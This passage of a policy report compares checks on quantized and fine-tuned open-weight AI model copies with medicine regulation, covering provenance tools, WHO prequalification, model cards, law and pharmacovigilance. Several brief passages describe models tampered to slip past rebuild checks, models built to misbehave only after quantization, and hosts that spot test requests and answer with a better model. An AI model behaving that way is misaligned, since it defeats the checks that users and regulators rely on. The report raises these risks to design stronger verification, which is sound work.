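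They then examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For 148 of these, an outsider could probably obtain the full-precision weights and any sample statistics used in the conversion. But only 19 model cards named the version of the conversion program, and none of the 198 repositories recorded the processor type and program settings that a checker would need. An outsider therefore could not repeat any of the conversions from the published record alone.

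It may still be possible to rebuild the files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each of four Qwen models, and later added an IBM Granite model. The table gives results for some of the 4-bit files on the kind of processor found in most PCs. A tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights.

| Model | Tensors matched using the model card | Tensors matched after adding the recipe |
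|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 170 of 339 | No change |

The recipe lists the format used for each tensor. Model cards gave only a general label such as "Q4_K_M", but the published file contains the full list, so a checker can read it there. Seven of the eight Qwen files rebuilt with the recipe matched the published files exactly. The exception came from an older version of the conversion program, and Liu and Tsai could not find the settings that had produced it. All the files came from one publisher, so other people's conversions may be harder to rebuild.

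Processors can also round differently. Suppose a processor that keeps three digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. During quantization, such differences can change the grid to which the program rounds a group of weights. On phone-type processors, only five of the eight Qwen files matched, even with the correct rounding setting. Using one rounding method everywhere removed most of these differences and raised one model's perplexity by 0.06%, but the program did not do this by default in September 2026.

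Exact matching matters because a checker who tolerates small differences leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about two million small, scattered changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without exceeding the differences that untampered rebuilds produce. A few well-chosen changes can have more effect than millions of random ones. In one test, their statistical checks missed small edits that made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

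Checking a random part of the file saves work but easily misses small changes. If 100 of a million blocks are altered, rebuilding 10,000 random blocks has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are altered, the chance falls to about 10%. Having a few independent laboratories rebuild whole files is more reliable, and if they publish the results, users don't have to do it themselves.

Some publishers also use sample text to measure which weights matter most, and a checker needs the resulting statistics to rebuild the file. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics from the same text, the results differed slightly, which changed 141 of 335 tensors in the rebuilt file, so publishers need to share their own statistics. The study did not cover the quantization methods AWQ or GPTQ. Fine-tuned models would be even harder to check, because a checker would need the training data and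 have to repeat the training.

### Comparing a copy's weights with its suspected parent

If a publisher provides no record, an investigator can look for traces of the original in the copy's weights. Fine-tuning and quantization usually change each weight only slightly, while models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they share a design.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, need the full weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width. Within each layer, they multiply the weights at the start and end of a calculation to get a square table *M* with *d* rows. Separately trained models can share a pattern along the diagonal of this table, so the method removes it:

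remainder = *M* − (sum of the diagonal of *M* ÷ *d*) × *I*

Here *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the remainders from matching layers. The score is the average across layers, and two models count as related if their score exceeds the highest score between models known to be independent.

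The score separated related from unrelated models without error in 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with 30 million weights. Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tune, scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The other seven models, which were independent of Llama 2, scored below 0.001. Because the threshold was set from only those seven, the formal guarantee limits the chance of a false match to one in eight, but the gap between related and independent models was very wide.

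Heavy retraining or deleting many weights lowers the score, and a determined person can disguise a model's origin. The method also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model inherits none of the other's weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir built their modelDNA tool for quick checks. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. It samples the same positions in every model and compares four features, including the sampled weights themselves and how widely weights vary in each layer. A statistical model uses these comparisons to estimate the probability that one model is the parent of another, and the tool names a parent only if that probability is at least 90%.

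The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a related pair was 94%, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 66%. By the rule of three, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%, even if the pairs were independent.

Low-precision copies are harder to classify. The tool can read GGUF files, and it matched a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B to its parent. But at four bits or fewer, rounding errors look much like light fine-tuning, so the tool can identify a copy's parent but not whether someone has also retrained the copy. An uploader could therefore fine-tune a model and describe it as a plain conversion, though an exact rebuild would expose this.

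The tool gives no verdict on AWQ and GPTQ files and cannot match a model if someone has added or removed layers. It can estimate the proportions of a merge if the investigator supplies the likely parents. For a merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%, but it did not label the model a merge, because the remaining evidence was too weak.

Similarity scores mean little without a comparison group. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before seeing it beside scores for unrelated pairs of models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool therefore reports scores for unrelated models alongside each result.

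### Working out which model came first

A similarity score between two models is the same in either order, so it cannot show which model was derived from the other. This matters when a developer discovers a fault in a model, because models derived from it may have inherited the fault, while the models it was derived from may not have it.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) infers which of two models was derived from the other by using a third model from the same family, called a witness. The models can be pictured as points on a map, with the parent at the centre, a fine-tuned model one kilometre to the east, and the witness, also fine-tuned, one kilometre to the north. From the parent, the other two models lie at right angles, so the cosine similarity of their directions is 0. From the eastern model, the parent lies to the west and the witness to the north-west, 45 degrees apart,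 so the similarity is 0.71. The method calculates this similarity from the models' weights for each of the two candidates and picks the one with the lower value as the parent.

With one witness, the method identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. These rates depend on the family trees that uploaders declared on Hugging Face, some of which could be wrong.

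The method is less reliable when a model has changed much less than the witness, or when two fine-tunes have changed in similar ways. Its accuracy was also lower, at about 82%, when distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings. Li and colleagues found that it still worked with 8-bit rounding, but the main quantization test did not cover the 4-bit copies that most people run on phones.

### Comparing answers

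An investigator who can use a company's chatbot but not download its weights can compare its answers with those of possible parent models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give each model the same short, random prompts and count how often the models choose the same next token. They leave out prompts with an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

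Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test includes control models that are not ancestors of the suspect. Suppose the suspect matches its possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 46%. The test divides the difference by its standard error:

*z* = 0.04 ÷ √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 3,000) = 3.1

If the true match rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests. With 500 prompts, *z* would be 1.3, which is inconclusive. The suspected parent must have a higher match rate than every control, and using more controls requires stronger evidence.

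Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also reported more false matches, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to ancestry. Choosing prompts on which the candidate models disagreed gave similar accuracy with only 500 prompts. When Li and colleagues applied the method to their own collection, it found 146 of 160 true pairs and made one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

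The result can depend on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues chose just four controls at random, fewer than 10% of the reported matches in the more varied of their two collections were correct. Two independent medical models may give similar answers simply because they cover the same subject, so the controls should include other medical models. Heavy retraining or deliberate changes to a model's answers can hide a true relationship.

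### Serial numbers and scratch codes on medicines

Medicine packs can carry records of origin too. A serial number identifies a single pack, and a pedigree records the sales that brought a medicine to the pharmacy. By July 2008, 29 US states required pedigrees, according to *Anti-Counterfeit Technologies*. A pedigree resembles a signed record of changes to a model, although wholesalers, unlike people who modify models, are not supposed to alter the product.

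Buyers in several African countries can check some medicine packs by scratching off a panel and texting the code underneath to a database, which replies that the code is genuine or fake. *Future Information Technology Tools for Fighting Substandard and Falsified Medicines* reports that more than 70 international drug companies used one such service, Sproxil, in countries including Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya. Nigeria legally requires these codes on malaria medicines.

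Sproxil has handled more than 28 million checks, according to *Tackling the global impact of substandard and falsified and unregistered/unlicensed anti-tuberculosis medicines*. That shows heavy use, but not how many people avoided a bad medicine. The same paper notes that the approach fails where phone reception is poor or people fear being tracked. There seems to be little published evidence on what the codes cost small sellers.

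The Nigerian survey by Gabel and colleagues suggests that codes can address only a small part of the quality problem. Of the 260 samples, only 45 could be checked with a code. About 66 samples failed laboratory tests, but only four were clearly falsified. Most of the other failed samples probably came from the manufacturers named on the packs, so a working code would have identified them as genuine. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* similarly warns that codes may give buyers false assurance, because Nigeria's regulator gives them only to registered products, but a registered product can still be of poor quality.

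### Genuine copies that have lost safety behaviour

A hash depends on the whole contents of a file, so anyone can use one to check a copy exactly, at almost no cost and without using up the file. A scratch code on a medicine pack checks only the number on the pack. Someone could put different tablets in a genuine pack, and a laboratory would have to destroy some of the tablets to test them. An app could store a list of known hashes and check files that people share between phones without an internet connection.

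But proof of origin does not show whether a copy kept its safety behaviour. The compressed models that lost most of their refusals in Kadadekar's study were genuine conversions of well-known originals. The useless Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt were also genuine conversions. A model that someone had designed to misbehave only after quantization would pass a rebuilding check too, because the conversion itself would be genuine.

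Provenance checks help most against falsified copies, by exposing a false name or an undeclared change. For substandard copies, they identify the original to use in an equivalence test. If a laboratory publishes a file's hash with its equivalence test results, anyone who has the file can confirm that it is the one the laboratory tested. They still need to run it as the laboratory did, because the hash does not cover a template or system prompt that an app adds later.

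## Certifying copies and their makers

A laboratory can show that a copy matches its original, but most buyers cannot judge whether to trust the laboratory. In a weakly regulated market, the government may not have its own laboratory. Many countries in this position rely on outside checks, often by the World Health Organization, when they buy medicines.

### How WHO checks medicines for other countries

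WHO assesses health products whose makers apply and publishes a list of those that pass, a process known as prequalification. It is not a regulator and cannot ban a product. It began checking vaccines in 1987 to advise the UN children's agency, UNICEF, on which ones to buy. It added medicines in 2001, and by the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 health products, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026).

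Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* describes how WHO prequalifies a product. WHO invites applications for particular products, such as a malaria drug at a given dose. The maker submits its test results and a description of its manufacturing process. Assessors aim to review these documents within 270 days, and inspectors usually visit the factory. If the product passes, WHO lists it and the sites that are allowed to make it. The maker must report later changes, and WHO can suspend the product or remove it from the list.

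The national regulator still has to approve the product, which can take two years. WHO can reduce the median time to 90 days by sharing its full assessment and inspection reports. Under this approach, called reliance, the national regulator makes its own decision without repeating all the work.

WHO also relies on other regulators. If a sufficiently mature regulator has already approved a product, WHO may do a shorter assessment. It lists some products on the basis of assessments and inspections by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. For vaccines, which vary more than ordinary generics, WHO accepts applications only from countries whose own regulator works properly.

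Much of the list's influence comes from large buyers. Most international procurement agencies require prequalification for the product types the programme covers. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, bases its own list on WHO's, according to *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* A maker that fails WHO's checks can therefore lose large contracts, even though WHO has no legal power over it.

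### What factory inspections find

Inspectors look for problems that a test of a few finished tablets could miss. In *Quality of medicines*, Geyer, Sousa and Silveira (2018) reviewed 255 reports from the Brazilian regulator's international inspections in 2015 and 2016. About 63% of the companies were rated satisfactory, 13% failed, and the rest received an intermediate grade. Inspectors most often found deficiencies in documentation and premises.

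These results do not show how many bad tablets reached patients. A factory with poor records may still make good medicine, and one that passes inspection may become careless later. WHO also agrees on inspection dates with factories in advance, which gives them time to prepare.

Inspecting foreign factories takes staff that many regulators lack. Tanzania's medicines regulator used 40 inspectors, in teams of two, to visit factories in Africa, Asia and Europe in 2019–20, according to *Good manufacturing practice inspections conducted by Tanzania medicines and medical devices authority*. A regulator that cannot inspect factories abroad can at least read WHO's published inspection reports.

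### How prequalified medicines compare with others

Prequalified medicines have failed laboratory tests much less often than others. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified samples failed, compared with 29 of 48 others. *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines* reports that none of 28 prequalified samples failed in southern Malawi.

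The benefit may extend to a maker's other products. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* covers 626 samples of generics made in countries without a stringent regulator and bought in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria. Overall, 21.1% were substandard, compared with 7.3% of the samples from 12 makers with published WHO inspection reports. WHO had not necessarily prequalified the products tested from those makers.

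Part of the difference probably arises because makers that expect to pass are more likely to apply. This matters little to a hospital choosing from the list, because a listed product is the safer choice either way. But it means that requiring every maker to go through the programme might improve quality by less than these comparisons suggest.

Checked medicines had lower median prices. The median price from the 12 inspected makers was 33% lower than from the other makers in the same group. In Tanzania, the median price of an adult course of malaria tablets was $5.28 for prequalified tablets and $7.93 for other brands (*Quality of Artemisinin-Containing Antimalarials in Tanzania's Private Sector*).

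The programme's weakness is its limited reach. According to Rethink Priorities, it covers only about 10% of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases in Western Cameroon* reports that only one of 506 samples was a prequalified product. Low coverage explains only part of that result, because three of the 13 types of medicine surveyed were eligible for the programme and shops still sold few of the approved versions.

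### A reliable seller in Ugandan villages

*Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a trial in Uganda that tested whether one reliable seller could improve the medicines other shops sold. The trial covered 99 villages in districts with a lot of malaria. In about half the villages, chosen at random, the charity Living Goods or its partner BRAC recruited a local woman to sell genuine malaria medicine for 20–30% less than the usual price.

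Almost a year later, mystery shoppers visited the villages' drug shops and asked for malaria medicine for a sick uncle. They bought a dose from each of the 93 shops that had it in stock. The researchers used a handheld scanner to compare six pills from each shop with genuine ones. The scanner cannot show why a pill fails, so the results do not distinguish substandard medicines from falsified ones.

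In villages without the new seller, 36.8% of shops sold medicine that failed the test. The new seller reduced that share by more than half. Prices in the other shops were about 16% lower, and households used about 30% more of the medicine overall.

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think this happened because a reliable seller nearby gave buyers a standard for judging other shops. Without that comparison, a shop can sell bad pills for a long time without losing customers, because a fever that continues after treatment may mean that the medicine was bad or that the patient never had malaria. Buyers cannot rely on appearance either. When ten people inspected the packs and guessed which were bad, their guesses explained only 3% of the variation in quality.

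That explanation fits an earlier account of the trial, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing Market Forces to Fight Fake Drugs*, which reports a smaller effect on quality in villages where many people held false beliefs about the causes of malaria. But the trial could not show how much of the improvement came from shops switching to better medicine and how much from bad shops closing. It also combined good quality with a low price and a saleswoman who visited homes, so it provides little evidence of what a quality label would do alone.

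The same mechanism would probably be weaker for AI models. A parent may eventually notice that a medicine does not work, but most people never ask a model a dangerous question, so they never learn that it no longer refuses to answer. A well-tested copy could still win users by being faster or better in the local language. Other uploaders might then copy its speed but not its safety behaviour. Most copies are also free, so a new supplier could not compete by charging less.

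### Why people who know the risk still buy informally

Most people in countries where poor-quality medicines are sold already know about them. *The role of constraints and information gaps in driving risky medicine purchasing* (Wagnild, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2020 survey of about 4,200 adults in four African countries. The first two rows of the table cover people whose families had bought or used medicines in the past year. The other rows cover those who had used an unofficial source, such as a street seller, grocery shop or friend, and gave their reasons.

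| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that some medicines are fake or poor quality | 81% | 91% | 78% | 78% |
| Had used an unofficial source in the past year | 26% | 14% | 29% | 31% |
| Reason: easy or closest | 62% | 51% | 81% | 63% |
| Reason: cheaper or free | 40% | 18% | 31% | 45% |
| Reason: distrust of hospitals or pharmacies | 4% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

The figures for reasons come from only 45 to 120 people per country, but convenience was the most common reason in all four countries. In Sierra Leone and Uganda, households with a disabled or chronically ill member were more likely to know about bad medicines and also more likely to use unofficial sources. These households may need medicine more often and find it harder to travel or pay.

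Wagnild and colleagues found that better-informed people in Sierra Leone and Uganda were more likely to check medicines, for example by reading the expiry date. Such checks have limited value when a bad medicine looks like a good one. The study could not show whether information also changed where people bought medicines.

A warning about untested models would probably have a similarly limited effect. Someone with a cheap phone and little mobile data will take the file that a friend or repair shop already has. A certified copy needs to be just as easy to get, which could mean giving it to repair shops on memory cards or making it the default in popular apps.

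### Certifying a file, its maker or its host

A certificate for an AI model could cover a single file, the person or company that makes copies, or a company that hosts the model for others. Each would need different checks.

| Subject of the certificate | What the certifier would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File | Origin, and equivalence to the original under stated settings | Any change to the file requires a new test |
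| Converter or fine-tuner | Records, templates, and tests before each release | A good process can still produce a bad copy |
| Host | Replies to test requests sent at unpredictable times | The host can change the model at any time |

A file certificate is the most reliable of the three, because it holds for every exact copy. It could list the file's hash and the template, settings and languages that the tests covered.

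Certifying a maker would take less work per file than certifying each copy. A few accounts handle a large share of repackaged models, and a certifier could inspect how they choose templates and record conversion settings. But quantization affects refusals differently across models, so a process that has produced 50 good files can still damage the next one. Certified makers would still need to test each file, and the certifier would need to repeat some of the tests.

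A certifier can inspect a host without warning by posing as an ordinary customer and sending test requests. The requests have to vary, or the host could learn to recognise them and answer them with a better model.

### A shared list of tested copies

Countries could share the work of certifying files, as they do with prequalified medicines. One laboratory would test a file and publish its hash, the test results and the full report. Other countries could then accept the result and add any tests they needed, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests in Hausa or Amharic.

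Regulators should find it easier to rely on another country's assessment for files than for medicines, because a tablet may deteriorate in a hot warehouse in transit. But a country that relied on English test results alone could approve a model that is unsafe for most of its people.

The cost would depend mainly on staff. Rethink Priorities estimates that WHO's programme costs $30–40 million a year, with the money coming mostly from donors and partly from makers' fees. Computing for a test of a small model costs only about $12. If translation, human checks and administration brought the total to $5,000 per file, $5 million would pay for tests of 1,000 files. That would cover only a small part of the market, but it could include the copies that schools and clinics use most.

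Governments and donors could agree to buy only products that use a listed copy. A health ministry can put this requirement in a contract without waiting for an AI law. The contract would need to cover the finished app, including its template and system prompt, and require a new test before any change to the model. It would not affect copies that people download for themselves.

Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies certify AI systems using criteria published by an international standards body. The certificates would determine who may use a system rather than whether a copy matches its original. One criterion they propose is whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. A strict version of that criterion would not help a ministry choose between ordinary copies, because none of the 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested would meet it.

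### Safety cards and labels on model hubs

Model hubs could show users which copies have passed a test, but at present they mostly rely on what uploaders write. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

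About 75% of the models had some safety information, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers searched for keywords, including general terms such as "capabilities", "availability" and "ecosystem", so a model card that used one of these words to describe the model's strengths could count as having safety information.

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that describes a model's ancestry, its safety training, how it responded to harmful requests, and what nobody has tested. Each card applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card, and the template recommends at least a spot check after any fine-tuning.

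This rule addresses a real problem, because uploaders often leave the original model's test results on a copy's page. But the template's list of changes that require a new safety evaluation includes distillation, merging and retraining, but not quantization. The template also makes numerical safety benchmarks optional. Someone converting a model could therefore fill in much of the card without discovering that the copy refuses only half as many requests as the original.

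Someone can also copy the card to a modified model. A hub could prevent this by linking the card to the file's hash and automatically removing the card when the file changes. The hub could then give tested copies a badge and show them first in search results. Chae and colleagues suggest badges and better visibility as incentives, and would let hubs restrict or remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

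An app's default settings may matter more than certification badges, because if the app offers a tested copy first, users get it without having to read anything. The app could also check files that users receive from friends against a list of tested copies.

### Proposed duties for people who modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with risks from modified models: regulating the people who modify models, requiring original developers to reduce the risks, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

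Duties on original developers affect fewer companies, but many of these duties would not work for open-weight models, because developers cannot control the models after release. A developer can still test before release how easily others could remove the safeguards, and it can tell people who modify the model which changes are risky.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance first, along with duties on original developers when governments regulate them. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm from modified models showed that these were needed. Those duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier met one of two conditions:

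- The modifier had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- The modifier had another reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable, for example because the developer had warned against the change or the new model was much more capable in a dangerous field.

The modifier would then have to register with an authority, describe the changes and explain the model's intended use. They would also have to show that the changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had taken measures to reduce it.

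These conditions would catch an openly altered model, at least if the authority could find its maker. They would miss many substandard copies, because someone who quantizes a model usually does not know that its refusals have weakened. Requiring a short refusal test for widely used copies would catch some of these, and people whose conversions are popular could no longer avoid the duty by not checking for weakened refusals.

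Williams and colleagues also draw on aviation. A major change to a certified aircraft requires a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect of the change on the whole aircraft. Minor changes need less scrutiny. For AI models, it is hard to know in advance which changes are minor, as the mixed results for 4-bit copies showed.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

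Hardly any ordinary copy comes close to that threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion more to reach it. The clinical assistant described earlier was trained on 8,000 consultations, which even at 1,000 tokens each is less than a millionth of the original's training data. Quantization involves little or no training, so it also falls far below the threshold.

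Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of the required documentation if they publish information about the model's design and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A licence that bans dangerous uses may not qualify as free and open-source, so a provider who adds such a ban could have to produce more documentation than one who allows every use.

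The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Under these rules, a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan, can become the provider of a high-risk system no matter how little computing power the adaptation took. The rules could cover a bank that fine-tunes a lending assistant, but not a volunteer who uploads a compressed chat model.

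California's law on frontier AI is even narrower. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law does not cover most open-weight models.

General laws in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda cover some uses of modified models. The data protection acts of Nigeria (2023), Kenya (2019) and Uganda (2019) give people some protection against important decisions made solely by automated means. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a biased model might be able to use these acts. Nigeria's 2018 consumer protection act also makes businesses liable for damage from defective goods and services.

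None of these acts requires anyone to test a modified model before releasing it. They are also hard to use against an anonymous uploader in another country who charges nothing. Even when the company is known, an injured person may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused the harm. For now, a purchasing contract is probably the most practical way for these governments to require testing.

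### Cost, exclusion and control

Small developers have good reason to worry about compulsory certification. Suppose a volunteer converts 20 models into ten formats each. Testing the 200 files at $12 each would cost $2,400 in computing, not counting the time spent checking results. A large company could afford this, but the volunteer might stop publishing. Williams and colleagues warn that such burdens fall hardest on small firms and could concentrate the market. Some developers might also ignore the rules if they expected little enforcement.

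Certification could hurt the people whom open models help most, such as speakers of languages that large companies neglect. It could also give established developers too much control, because a developer that sells access to its own model has a reason to make approval difficult for cheaper copies. Researchers also worry that new rules would restrict legitimate experiments, including work on safety failures.

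Experience with medicines partly eases these concerns. More than 40% of prequalified medicines come from makers in low- and middle-income countries, and in the comparisons above the checked products were cheaper. Rethink Priorities could not establish whether WHO's fees deter some of these makers from applying. Medicine makers can recover the cost of testing through sales, but people who give models away have no sales income, so donors or hubs would need to pay for their tests.

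Supporters of compulsory rules point out that voluntary labels miss the worst copies, because someone who has hidden a change will not apply for a certificate. At first, most harmless copies would have no certificate either, so users could infer very little from its absence. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. They also argue that a lack of credible voluntary measures could lead governments to impose stricter ones.

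A reasonable compromise would be to require tests only for copies that are widely downloaded or used in public services, and to pay for the tests from shared funds. Experimental uploads with few users could stay exempt if their pages said they were untested. This would reduce accidental harm without imposing the same costs on every hobbyist.

No certificate will deter someone who wants a model without safeguards. Hubs could make such models harder to find by removing the few accounts that publish the most popular ones, but anyone who already has the files can upload them elsewhere.

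## Monitoring copies already in use

Drug regulators keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it, because trials can miss rare reactions, the effects of long-term use and problems in groups they didn't include. Regulators rely mainly on health workers and patients to report suspected harm. Collecting and analysing these reports is called pharmacovigilance. Most derivative models reach users without a safety test, so reports could be the first evidence that a copy is faulty. But a model running on someone's phone usually doesn't send anyone a record of its answers.

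### From a patient's reaction to a recall

Suppose a patient in Uganda falls ill after starting a new HIV drug. A nurse can report the illness on a paper form, or the patient can report it through a phone app, WhatsApp or a free telephone line (Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*). The report goes to the National Pharmacovigilance Centre. Staff at such a centre replace the reporter's description with standard terms, so that "itchy skin" and "pruritus" count as the same reaction. They also judge whether the drug could have caused the reaction.

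The centre can then send the report to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's shared database, which held 36.5 million reports in October 2023. Analysts search it for signals, which are pairings of a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often, and experts review each one. If the experts conclude that the drug probably caused the reaction, the regulator can add a warning to the label, write to doctors or recall the product. Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025) describe these steps in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*.

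### The proportional reporting ratio

A common way to look for signals is to compare one product's reports with those for all other products. In this invented example, the reaction is liver damage.

| | Reports that name liver damage | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 20 | 200 |
| All other products | 100 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the first product's share by the share for the others:

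ratio = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if it meets four conditions: there are at least three reports of the reaction, the ratio is at least 2, the 95% confidence interval lies above 1, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. Here the interval runs from 6.3 to 15.8 and the statistic is about 137, so the product easily meets all four.

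A ratio of 10 does not mean that the product is ten times as dangerous as the others. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out that nobody knows how many people took it. People who took it without trouble do not appear in the database, so the 20 reports could come from a product taken by 2,000 patients or by two million.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. If a news story prompted 800 more reports about the same product, all of them about headaches, liver damage would make up 20 of 1,000 reports, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2 even though the product's effect on the liver had not changed. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but measuring the risk takes a different kind of study.

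### Missing reports and missing details

Most adverse drug reactions never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many the reporting system had received. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94% across all the studies and 85% in the 19 that looked at particular serious reactions.

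Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of the 674 cases had been reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, about 72% of severe skin reactions had been reported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and cites an estimate from 2006. A figure such as 94% is therefore only a rough guide to any one country today.

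Under-reporting does not always hide a signal. If people report the same fraction of every reaction to every product, all the numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. But a product with few users may then have too few reports to count as a signal.

Poorer countries contribute very few reports of adverse drug reactions. WHO's African Region has roughly 15% of the world's people but had supplied only 1.1% of the reports in VigiBase by October 2023. Its total had quadrupled since 2015, but its share had barely changed because other regions were reporting more too. Reporting can improve quickly within a country. In Ghana, it rose from 13 to 126 reports per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2023).

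More reports help only if someone analyses them. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists from 34 low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa. All 50 said their country had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 54% said it had them for detecting signals. Half did not know what share of the reports had been analysed. Most safety decisions in these countries followed actions taken in richer ones. One exception was in Eritrea, where local reports linked a malaria treatment to movement disorders in children and young adults.

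Many reports also leave out which product the patient took. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites a Dutch study of reports on biological medicines, which can vary between batches. Of those reports, 76% included a traceable brand name, but only 5% included a batch number. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that the US and Canadian databases contained about 30% of the details assessed, and Denmark's contained 51%.

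Zakumumpa and colleagues interviewed health workers and patients at 12 Ugandan HIV clinics to find out why reports lack details. Patients often could not name the brand or batch, and some went six months between appointments and had forgotten what happened by the next one. Others kept quiet because they feared losing a drug that worked well. Health workers worried that a full report would invite scrutiny of their own decisions, and many saw little point in reporting because they heard nothing back.

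### How long it took to find the contaminated cough syrups

Since 2022, syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol have killed hundreds of children. Both chemicals are industrial solvents that damage the kidneys. The best-documented outbreak was in The Gambia. The dates below come from Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023), in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*.

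| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since import |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | The syrups enter the country | 0 |
| 26 July | A children's kidney specialist alerts the health ministry | 35 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for help | 63 |
| 7 September | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrups | 78 |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends imports from the manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals | 105 |
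| 5 October | WHO issues a worldwide alert | 106 |

The first failure was that neither the manufacturer's checks nor the importing country's stopped the syrups before children fell ill. Reporting then worked fairly well. A specialist at the only teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of children with kidney failure, even though the country kept no routine figures for comparison.

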